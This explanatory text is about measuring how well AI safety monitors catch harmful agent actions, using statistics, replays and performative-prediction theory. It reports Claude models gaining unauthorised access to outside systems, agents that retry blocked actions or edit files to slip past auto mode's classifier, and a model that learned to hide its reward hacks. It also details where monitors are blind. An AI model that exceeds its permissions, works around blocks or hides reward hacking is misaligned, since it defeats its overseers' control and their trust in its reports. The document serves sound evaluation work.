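Evaluators can be sure of a planted case's label partly because they can choose a clear case. Real cases that people find hard to label, such as an agent's mistake about what its user had agreed to, may also be hard for the monitor. If so, a test set made only of clear cases would overstate the monitor's sensitivity.

The choice of test cases can greatly change a monitor's measured miss rate. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested the same monitor on the same tasks and measured miss rates from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they produced the harmful cases. A sampling interval would not have shown this variation, because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling cases of the same kind.

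Real incidents provide a check, although there are few of them. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four began as cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet connection but were misconfigured, which shows that a test is harmless only if its environment is properly sealed. Anthropic then ran its monitors on the records of three incidents to see what they would have caught.

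Auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in another and 7% in the third. Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped the harm in the first two incidents but might not have in the third. Part of Anthropic's offline monitoring system flagged about half of the actions during one attack but only about 1% in another, and it would probably have missed the second attack.

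These percentages can't be compared directly with the 89% from the experiment with testers. They count every action in a long run, including many that may have been harmless, and a single block can sometimes end an attack. The exercises were also unlike ordinary coding, and Anthropic doesn't use auto mode in them. Even so, the range from 7% to 66% is a reason to doubt that one miss rate can describe a monitor's performance on all kinds of real harm.

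Known incidents are a biased sample too. Anthropic found these incidents by searching its records with AI, and its first search left out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Any such collection will be missing harms that are hard for both a monitor and a search to recognise.

### Reweighting by type of case

If planted cases differ from real ones mainly in the mix of types, an evaluator can correct for the difference. Suppose the harm in the worked example consists of destructive commands, data leaks and agents granting themselves excessive permissions. The evaluator plants 200 cases, most of them destructive commands because those are easy to write. The monitor flags 173, an apparent sensitivity of 86.5%.

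To correct this, the evaluator takes the number of correct flags of each type in real traffic and divides it by the monitor's sensitivity to planted cases of that type:

| Type | Planted cases | Planted cases flagged | Correct flags in real traffic | Estimated real harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Destructive commands | 140 | 133 (95%) | 475 | 500 |
| Data leaks | 40 | 30 (75%) | 225 | 300 |
| Excessive permissions | 20 | 10 (50%) | 100 | 200 |
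| Total | 200 | 173 (86.5%) | 800 | 1,000 |

The corrected sensitivity is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. Weighting the types by their shares of the correct flags would be simpler but would give 84%, because the types the monitor often misses are under-represented among its flags.

The types that the monitor is worst at need the most planted cases. With only 20 cases of excessive permissions, the monitor's sensitivity to them could plausibly be between 30% and 70%. That uncertainty alone would put its overall sensitivity between about 71% and 85%.

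Reweighting cannot help if planted cases are easier to catch than real ones of the same type. Suppose the monitor catches half of the planted permission cases but only a quarter of the real ones. The 100 correct flags then come from 400 real harms instead of 200, and the overall sensitivity is 67%, but the table would look the same. The method also fails for a type that the monitor never flags, because there is no count to scale up, and for a type that the evaluator never planted, because there is no sensitivity to apply. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

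OpenAI has measured how much these problems matter when predicting how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a representative sample of conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers compared the rates with those in real use after release. They also tried predicting the rates from difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

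The difficult prompts covered only disallowed content, such as sexual content. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all types of misbehaviour that changed this much, the representative sample's accuracy was 84%. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding weaknesses, but they are poor predictors of how often those weaknesses will matter.

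Williams and colleagues then separated the error in their predictions for the model GPT-5.4 into error from the mix of conversations and error from the test environment. They had the model reply again to conversations from its own deployment, so the mix was right and any remaining error came from the environment, for example from tools that behaved differently. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. In the worst case, they had predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its search tool as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest error of any type would have been about 2.5-fold. Reweighting could reduce only the error from the mix of conversations, and only if the evaluator had recorded the features that made the difference.

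Outside evaluators usually cannot sample private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 types of misbehaviour in the replies with the rates in real use. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. This is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old and the rates ranged from very rare to common.

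However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six types of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting what work the model had done. Sheahan and Carroll note that WildChat consists mostly of short chats and has few of the long, tool-using tasks in which such failures arise. Giving more weight to technical conversations might help a little, but it could not supply the missing tools, files and intermediate steps.

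Both studies measured how often models misbehave, so the sizes of their errors don't apply to a monitor's miss rate. But an evaluator who plants cases in an agent's work faces the same two problems. Apollo addresses part of the second problem by inserting attacks into real coding trajectories, though the attacks themselves are still artificial. To check whether the monitor treats them like real attacks, the evaluator needs at least some real harmful cases of the same type, which random audits and incident reports can provide.

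## Monitors that block an agent partway through a task

A planted command tests a single verdict, but an agent's task can involve hundreds of actions, and each verdict affects the actions that follow. If the monitor allows a command, the agent sees the result and carries on, but if the monitor blocks it, the agent sees a refusal and tries another approach. After a block, the log records a run (the sequence of actions an agent takes on one task) that would not have happened without the monitor, and nobody sees how the original run would have continued.

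In the worked example, 1,000 of the 100,000 cases are harmful whatever the monitor does. When each case is a step in an agent's run, the number of harmful cases can depend on the monitor, because blocking one step can lead to further harmful attempts. The same problem arises with control protocols, which route an agent's work according to a monitor's verdict.

### One run through auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Suppose a user makes this request, and the agent wrongly concludes that a colleague's job, for ticket 4819, is stale as well. The run could go like this:

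| Step | The agent's action | Auto mode's response |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the jobs on the cluster | Allows it |
| 2 | Cancels both jobs with one command | Blocks it |
| 3 | Cancels the colleague's job on its own | Blocks it |
| 4 | Tries to cancel the colleague's job with a script | Blocks it, then pauses |

After each block, auto mode tells the agent not to work around it. Here the agent keeps trying and reaches the limit of three blocks in a row, so auto mode pauses. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, the user then gets an ordinary approval prompt, and approving the action turns auto mode back on. The separate count of all blocks in the session resets only when it reaches its own limit of 20.

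The agent took steps 3 and 4 only because auto mode blocked step 2. If auto mode had allowed step 2, the colleague would have lost the job, but the log would contain one harmful action instead of three. Retries like these raise the share of harmful steps even when users and agents have not changed, which is a problem for any method that takes the harm rate from before launch. Such methods are safer when they count whole runs instead of single steps, since users start much the same tasks with or without the monitor.

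The number of blocks in a run also depends on what happens at the limit. In March 2026, auto mode ended a run that reached the limit if there was no user to ask. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. An agent that keeps trying blocked actions could therefore produce far more blocks now than in March, even with the same classifier. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a different limit and aborts the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

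### Counting steps or counting runs

Suppose agents on ten tasks each attempt one forbidden action. In eight of the runs, the monitor blocks the first attempt and four retries, with enough permitted actions in between to avoid the limit. In the other two, it allows the first attempt. The monitor's sensitivity is 95% by step (40 of 42 forbidden actions flagged) but 80% by run (8 of 10). The five attempts in a blocked run are one test repeated, so counting them separately gives extra weight to the runs in which the monitor caught the forbidden action.

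A step-level figure can also exaggerate how much harm the monitor prevents. Suppose the monitor has an 80% chance of blocking each attempt, and the agent retries until it succeeds or has been blocked three times. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of three blocks is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The forbidden action goes through in the other 49% of runs, although the monitor blocks 80% of attempts. In practice, a classifier will often give similar commands the same verdict, so the monitor probably prevents the action in between 51% and 80% of runs.

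False alarms also add up over the course of a task. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, a run with 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. Retries can inflate the number of false blocks. When Ji and colleagues asked agents to restart services, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 authorised actions, partly because agents whose command had been blocked retried the same restarts one by one.

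Evaluators must also decide which actions to count in the denominator of a denial rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. Those 7 denials are about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops to ask the user.

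Sometimes a monitor misses an early step and catches a later one, such as when it lets an agent read a password file at step 5 but blocks the upload at step 9. Step-level scoring records one miss and one catch, but the passwords never left the machine. If the monitor had first flagged the agent at step 10, after the upload, the run would still count as flagged even though the passwords had already left the machine.

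Some recent evaluations therefore also score timing. *StepSafe* (2026) counts a run as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step, but gives no credit for prevention if the intervention comes after the last preventable action. *PASTABench* (2026) requires the first interruption to come before the harmful step and to identify the right kind of risk.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) assembled 9,429 coding-agent runs modelled on incidents. A monitor with 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of the runs in which the agent went wrong, but its alerts were no more likely than randomly timed ones to come within a few steps of the point where the agent went off course.

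A monitor is also more likely to flag at least one action in a longer run. One that flagged 5% of actions at random would flag 95% of 60-step runs. On one benchmark, Trębacz and colleagues count a run as caught if Auto-review would reject at least one of its actions, and they report a recall of 96.1%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since Auto-review rejects only about 1% of requests in ordinary use. However, the figure is not comparable with the 90.3% they report for synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, and it doesn't show whether the rejection would have come in time.

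To measure how well a monitor protects users, an evaluator should count the harmful runs that the monitor stops before the harm occurs. Step-level results are more useful for finding which commands the classifier misjudges. The evaluator should still treat each run as one unit when calculating the confidence interval for a step-level figure, because 40 blocks from eight runs are much weaker evidence than 40 blocks from 40 runs.

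### When a block ends the run

Some monitors stop the whole run. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring can stop a conversation, and OpenAI's API offers no general way to resume it. The log then lacks the steps the agent would have taken next, including any that the monitor would have missed.

Suppose 100 runs would each include a forbidden deletion followed by a forbidden upload. The monitor catches 90% of deletions but only 30% of uploads. If agents continue after a block without retrying, the log contains 200 forbidden actions, of which the monitor catches 120, or 60%. If a flag ends the run, the monitor stops 90 runs at the deletion. Only 10 reach the upload, where it catches 3. In total, it catches 93 of 110 forbidden actions, or 85%. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but ending runs early keeps most of the uploads it would have missed out of the log.

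Medical researchers have a similar problem, called censoring, when patients leave a study early. Standard corrections assume that the patients who left would have fared like similar patients who stayed. That assumption is hard to defend here because the monitor ends runs when they look dangerous.

### Why one evaluation found 17% misses and another 81%

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of auto mode avoided some of these complications by scoring single actions. It used three sets of cases:

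| Test set | Cases | Error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real tool calls by employees | 10,000 | 0.4% false positives | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% misses | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% misses | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The 52 actions include only those that an employee denied or someone flagged later. If the oversteps that nobody noticed are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17%. The interval does not account for this possibility.

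The classifier missed fewer of the synthetic cases, even though many involved disguised actions. One likely reason is that consent was less often in doubt in these cases. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent, and users rarely intend an agent to send secrets such as passwords to an unknown website.

Ji and colleagues built a test around doubtful consent. They wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, delete branches, restart services or remove old stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. At the vague end, a user might say only "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, the researchers had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 253 actions that changed something:

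| | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The 95% interval for the 81% figure is 74% to 87%. It comes from resampling whole requests, so it accounts for actions in the same run being related.

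File edits explain part of the gap between 17% and 81%. The classifier skips edits inside the user's project because users can normally review and reverse them. In the test, the project contained files that listed the jobs and stored objects, and an agent that couldn't find the usual command for removing something often edited the list instead. In the earlier example, an agent blocked from cancelling the colleague's job could have deleted the job's entry from such a file, and the classifier would not have checked the edit. One task, removing old stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%.

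The classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check, most likely because of the choice of cases. The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, with names that differed by only a few characters. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so it often cannot determine who owns a job that the user never named. It was more likely to flag commands that affected many targets at once than a precise command aimed at the wrong target.

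The two miss rates therefore describe different kinds of action, as Ji and colleagues stress. The classifier's miss rate in everyday use depends on how common each kind is, which neither evaluation measured. If a tenth of overeager actions resembled the ambiguous ones and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the classifier would miss about 22% of those it checked. If half resembled the ambiguous ones, it would miss about 44%.

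Both also describe auto mode as it was in spring 2026. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, which now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6. It still doesn't check most edits inside the project.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with no permission checks. Agents completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. With only one run per request in each condition, a difference of four could easily be chance. But unlike the miss rate, this comparison measures what happened by the end of the task, including whatever agents did after a block.

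### Replaying a run with and without the block

A doctor cannot treat a patient, undo the treatment and then see what would have happened without it. A developer can come close with an agent, because software can be copied. The method is:

1. Save the agent's conversation, files and running processes just before the flagged command.
2. In one copy, let the command run and the agent finish its task.
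3. In another copy, return the denial and let the agent finish.
4. Repeat both many times, because the agent's choices vary from run to run.

In the first copy, the share of runs that end in harm estimates the chance of harm without the intervention, and in the second it estimates the chance with it. Inside the sandbox, the evaluator can therefore observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same case, which is not usually possible.

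With 30 runs of each copy, and harm in 40% of one group and 4% of the other, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 30 samples with an intervention and 30 without to study the monitoring of models' reasoning. They warn that when an intervention has no effect, chance will make it appear to increase the behaviour being studied in about half of cases. A developer who picked the flags where blocking seemed to help most, and then reported the average benefit from the same runs, would overstate the benefit. To avoid this bias, Guan, Wang and colleagues use 60% of the samples to choose cases and the other 40% to measure the effect.

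*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a working monitor that uses saved states. Caper runs each command in a sandbox and records what the command changed, which sensitive files it read and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the saved state.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and in only 1.0% of the safe twins. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

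In one example, a user asked an agent to update a database with a standard command that would also delete three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, and it deleted the tables. When Caper blocked it, the agent made a backup, ran only the part of the update that the user wanted, and finished the task with the tables intact. An ordinary log would record only one of these two outcomes.

Restoring a saved state cannot undo anything that has left the sandbox, such as an email or a change to another company's server. Caper therefore disables the network, so it can record an attempted upload but not how the receiving server would have responded. A harmful program could also detect the sandbox and delay its harmful behavior.

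### How close a replay comes to production

Once the two copies diverge, the agent in each will ask for information that the original run never requested. Williams and colleagues dealt with this problem in their simulations of new OpenAI models. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times, and the responses depend on code, servers and other people's work, all of which keep changing. Rebuilding all of this exactly is often impractical, and letting the agent use the real systems would risk the harm the developer is trying to study.

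Their solution was to have a language model write the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. A second model compared each simulated continuation with the real one and guessed which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the second model chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

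If the simulator produces a believable list of jobs but leaves out the colleague's, the replay will miss the harm. Wu and colleagues found a related weakness when they replaced Caper's observations with a model's predictions of what each command would do. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm stayed low, at 3.9%, but the monitor now blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. An evaluator who relied on predicted effects could similarly mistake many false alarms for correct flags.

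Simulations based on real conversations are harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are, so an agent is less likely to behave differently because it has noticed the test. When OpenAI asked a model whether each record came from a test or from real use, the model labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

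Across three model releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

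These forecasts covered one reply at a time, so they provide little evidence about a replay that continues for dozens of replies after a block. Before trusting a longer replay on commands that the monitor blocked, a developer could test it on commands that the monitor allowed and check whether it reproduces the real consequences recorded in the log.

### Estimating a new monitor's results from old logs

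Replaying thousands of runs takes a lot of compute, so a developer may hope to evaluate a new monitor with logs from the old one. This becomes difficult at the first step where the new monitor would have given a different verdict, because the rest of the logged run is a response to the old verdict.

Off-policy evaluation is a way to use such logs. It requires the old monitor to have made some verdicts at random and recorded their probabilities. Each run then receives a weight, w. To calculate it, the developer takes the following ratio for every verdict in the run and multiplies the ratios together:

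new monitor's probability of giving that verdict / old monitor's probability of giving it

If Y is 1 for a run that ended in harm and 0 otherwise, the average of w × Y over all logged runs estimates the harm rate under the new monitor. The method assumes that the agent would respond the same way to the same verdicts, so the probabilities of the agent's choices cancel out of the formula.

Suppose the old monitor blocked each suspicious command with a probability of 50%, and the new one would block with a probability of 80%. Each block in the log multiplies the weight by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and each command allowed multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. After ten suspicious commands, a run in which the old monitor blocked all ten has a weight of about 110, while a run in which it allowed all ten has a weight of about 0.0001. A small number of runs soon dominates the average:

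| Suspicious commands per run | Effective sample size of 10,000 logged runs |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7,400 |
| 5 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 460 |
| 20 | 21 |

A real safety monitor would randomize much less. Suppose the old monitor releases only 5% of the commands it flags, at random, and the new monitor would allow three of those flagged commands in the same run. The old monitor would release all three in only one such run in 8,000, and that run would have a weight of 8,000. If the old monitor blocked every command it flagged, there would be no runs in which all three were released.

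The developer can reduce the variance somewhat by weighting each harm only by the verdicts that came before it, since later verdicts could not have affected it. The developer can also avoid the multiplication by making one random choice for the whole run, as Manapat recommends for payment sessions. But the developer then learns only what happens when the monitor releases every flag in a run, and a new monitor would usually release some and block others.

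For long runs, combining logs with replay is often better. The log is valid for both monitors, without weighting, up to the first step where they disagree. In the job cancellation example, if the new monitor would have allowed the command at step 2, the developer can keep step 1, discard steps 3 and 4, and replay the run from the state saved just before step 2. The developer only needs to replay the runs in which the monitors disagree, as long as the old monitor saved the state at each step where they might disagree.

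## When users, attackers and models respond to the monitor

A replay can show how one agent responds to a block, but over weeks and months, everyone who uses the system may respond as well. Suppose the monitor in the worked example gets a reputation for catching people, and half of those with harmful requests go elsewhere. Harmful cases fall from 1,000 to 500. The monitor flags 400 of them and still wrongly flags 1,200 harmless cases. Its sensitivity stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 1.2%, but its precision falls from 40% to 25% (400 of 1,600). A developer who tracked only precision would think the monitor had got worse, although it had deterred 500 harmful cases.

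In practice, the people who leave will probably be the ones whose requests the monitor catches, since the others have little reason to go. Suppose 800 of the harmful cases each month come from people the monitor always catches and 200 from people it always misses. If half of the people it catches give up each month, the figures change like this:

| Month | Harmful cases flagged | Harmful cases missed | Sensitivity | Precision | Harms that occur |
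|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Launch | 800 | 200 | 80% | 40% | 280 |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 67% | 25% | 240 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 14% | 220 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 33% | 8% | 210 |

Both of the monitor's main scores fall sharply, even though the monitor stays the same and less harm occurs every month. The fall is not due to measurement error, since a perfect audit in the third month would also give a sensitivity of 33%. It would be wrong to conclude from these scores that the monitor had deteriorated.

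Innocent users can leave too, and the monitor will look better if its false flags drive them away. If half of the users it wrongly flags switched to another company, false flags would fall from 1,200 to 600 and precision would rise to 57%.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction treats such changes as part of the prediction problem. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when a developer deploys that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a case Z, then its performative risk is:

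PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both its answers and the cases it will be given. An ordinary test set keeps the cases fixed, so it measures only the change in the answers.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data would return the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check, because the developer needs only one model and the data it produced. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how the world would respond to every alternative.

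For example, suppose one type of command would end in harm 40% of the time if nobody intervened. The monitor gives every such command the same risk estimate, θ, and reviewers check more carefully when the estimate is higher, which lowers the harm rate to 0.40 − 0.5θ. A monitor trained on data from before launch estimates 40%, and the harm rate falls to 20%. The developer retrains on the new data and gets an estimate of 20%, so reviewers check less carefully and the harm rate rises to 30%. Further retraining gives estimates of 30%, 25%, 27.5% and so on, until the estimate settles at about 26.7%. The harm rate is then also about 26.7%, so the model is stable.

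If the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, the optimal estimate is 32.5%. Harm then occurs 23.8% of the time, so the optimal model overstates the risk. Its average loss is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.189 compared with 0.196), because the higher estimate makes harm rarer and rare outcomes are easier to predict. A safety team would usually want neither model's estimate, because the decision to check a command depends on the untreated risk of 40%.

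### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if three conditions hold:

- The data respond gradually. Moving the parameters by some distance changes the distribution by at most ε times that distance.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope with respect to the parameters changes at a limited rate, β, as the parameters or the data change.
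- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ.

Retraining then converges if ε is less than γ/β, and the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. For the squared loss in the example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. Here ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round.

If reviewers respond three times as strongly, the harm rate is 0.40 − 1.5θ, or zero if that is negative. An estimate of 40% then reduces the harm rate to zero. The retrained model's estimate is 0%, so reviewers stop checking and the harm rate returns to 40%. The estimates alternate between 40% and 0% for as long as the developer keeps retraining.

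Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Performative Prediction* shows that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

A bank with self-fulfilling forecasts could have this problem. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults at a rate of 10% plus 0.8 times the predicted risk, because the bank charges them more when it predicts a higher risk. Retraining converges to a prediction of 50%, and half of the borrowers then default, which gives an average squared loss of 0.25. If the bank had predicted 0%, only 10% would have defaulted and the loss would have been 0.10. The stable prediction has a higher loss than any other, although the bank's records would show it to be perfectly calibrated.

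Most earlier research on convergence assumed that data respond gradually to changes in the model, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). A hard block can violate this assumption. Suppose a script sends the same command 500 times, the monitor scores it at 0.39, and the blocking threshold is 0.40. An update that adds 0.02 to the score blocks all 500 commands at once. An update of 0.0002 would do the same if the score started just below the threshold, so no finite sensitivity bound ε covers every case. If traffic instead consists of many different commands with widely spread scores, a small update moves only a few of them over the threshold, and the overall response may be gradual enough.

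The conditions on the loss are also hard to meet. A count of wrong verdicts jumps when a verdict changes, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. Retraining may still converge in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

An adaptive attacker violates a different assumption of the basic theory, that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Attackers remember what failed and what worked, so a developer who brings back last year's monitor will not see last year's attacks. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify adversarial attacks as a special case of performative prediction and also cover versions of the theory in which the data depend on earlier deployments too, so the framework can describe this behaviour. But a developer cannot rely on the basic convergence result while attackers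 are still learning.

### Retraining on prevented harm

Something close to the alternation between 40% and 0% can also happen in the worked example. Suppose the 2,000 flagged cases are all of one recognisable type, and the developer flags any type with an estimated risk above 10%. Because the intervention prevents most of the harm, the log records harm in only 4% of these cases, compared with 40% without the intervention. A monitor retrained on this log estimates the risk at 4% and clears the whole type.

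The following month, all 1,000 harmful cases end in harm, compared with 280 before. The developer retrains again, the estimate returns to 40%, and the monitor resumes flagging the cases. Harms alternate between 280 and 1,000 a month. Checking each new model against the latest log would not help, because the retrained model's estimate of 4% matches that log exactly.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates a similar sequence. The first round has no warning system, and about half of the cases end badly. In the second, a model trained on the first round's data raises an alarm whenever the predicted risk exceeds 50%. Somebody acts on each alarm and prevents the bad outcome, so only about 1 in 33 cases ends badly. The third round's model is trained on the second round's data, in which the alarms had prevented most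 bad outcomes. It therefore underestimates the risk, and bad outcomes become more common again.

They propose measuring the "retraining effect", the average outcome with the new model in use minus the average with the old one. In the worked example, this is 720 extra harms in the first month after retraining. They prove that data from the deployed system alone cannot determine this effect or the risk without the system. A developer needs either to randomise whether the system is in use or to measure extra variables that account for all of its influence on the outcome. In a hospital, a record of what staff did after each alarm might be enough. Such a record would not help with a monitor that blocks every flagged case, because the response to a flag never varies.

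Gower-Winter and Krempl cite two related failures. A 2021 paper by Liley and colleagues showed that naively updating a model can degrade its performance when its predictions affect outcomes. In work by Adam and colleagues, people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and the model's false positive rate rose when it later trained on data it had already made predictions about.

These errors go in opposite directions, and the way a safety team labels flagged cases determines which one it gets. If the team labels them by what happened next, it marks prevented harms as harmless, and the next monitor flags too little. If it labels every blocked case as harmful, the next monitor learns to repeat the 1,200 false alarms in the worked example. With either method, the 200 misses may be labelled harmless. A misuse classifier trained on labels of whether each case broke the rules largely avoids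 the first error, but it can still make the second if the labellers see the old classifier's verdict.

### What past verdicts reveal about their own effect

A developer could keep the data from a deployed monitor and try to learn how its predictions changed the outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies this approach, in which the developer trains a second model to predict the outcome from both the case's features and the first model's prediction. The second model can then estimate what would happen if a new monitor gave the same case a different score.

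Usually, though, a monitor gives the same score to any two cases with the same features, so the score's effect can't be separated from the effect of the features. Suppose the score is always twice the number of sensitive files a command touches, and the harm rate in the log rises by 1 percentage point per file. Each file might add 1 percentage point of risk, with the score having no effect. Or each file might add 5 percentage points, with reviewers removing 2 for every point of the score. That removes 4 per file and also leaves a rise of 1. Both explanations fit the log equally well, however many commands it contains.

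Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which a developer can tell them apart. In the simplest, the predictions are partly random, as when a monitor gives yes-or-no verdicts and some of its flags are released at random. For this to work, the old monitor must have had some chance of giving each case the score the new one would give.

The second situation arises when the monitor's score follows a more complicated pattern than the harm itself. Suppose the score in the example is the square of the number of files, and reviewers remove half a percentage point of risk for each point of the score. If each file still adds 5 percentage points of risk, the harm rate for one to four files is 4.5%, 8%, 10.5% and 12%. The harm rate rises by less with each file, and a developer who knows that the files' own effect is a straight line can attribute the slowdown to the score. If the files'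 own effect is not a straight line, the developer's estimate of the score's effect will be wrong.

The third uses discrete verdicts, which allow a regression discontinuity comparison at the threshold. But applying the result far from the threshold requires the verdict to change the risk of harm by the same amount in every case, which blocks are unlikely to do. If a block prevents 90% of harm, it removes 9 percentage points from a case with a 10% risk and 81 from a case with a 90% risk. An evaluator who measured 9 points at the threshold and applied that figure to every case would greatly underestimate the effect on the most dangerous ones.

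In experiments with US census data and simulated effects, using the old predictions as an input produced reliable forecasts in each of these three situations. When none of them applied, forecasts for a new model were worse with the old predictions than without them. Recording scores is therefore necessary for this method but doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts. A developer who keeps only the transcripts and outcomes can't use the method, so the log should also include the monitor's scores, its version and any random choices it made.

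The paper also gives a reason to update models gradually. If a prediction's effect on the outcome is linear with strength α, a model trained under the old predictions has an extra squared error of α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. With α at 0.5, predictions that differ by 0.2 add 0.01 to the error, and halving the difference reduces the added error to 0.0025. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend small updates near the range the data cover. A safety team that discovers a serious weakness may have to make a larger update, and would then need new evidence instead of an extrapolation from the old log.

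All of this assumes that predictions affect outcomes without changing who uses the system or what they ask for. That assumption fails when the monitor deters users or leads them to reword their requests. A second model trained on last month's users cannot estimate the behaviour of people who left, or of people who will arrive with different requests.

### Models trained against a monitor

Training shifts an AI model's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher reward. If a monitor's flags reduce the reward, training can make misbehaviour either rarer or harder for the monitor to detect. The second result is more likely when the misbehaviour itself still earns a reward.

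*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, also called reward hacks, earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that passes a particular test without solving the problem.

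According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training. But features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

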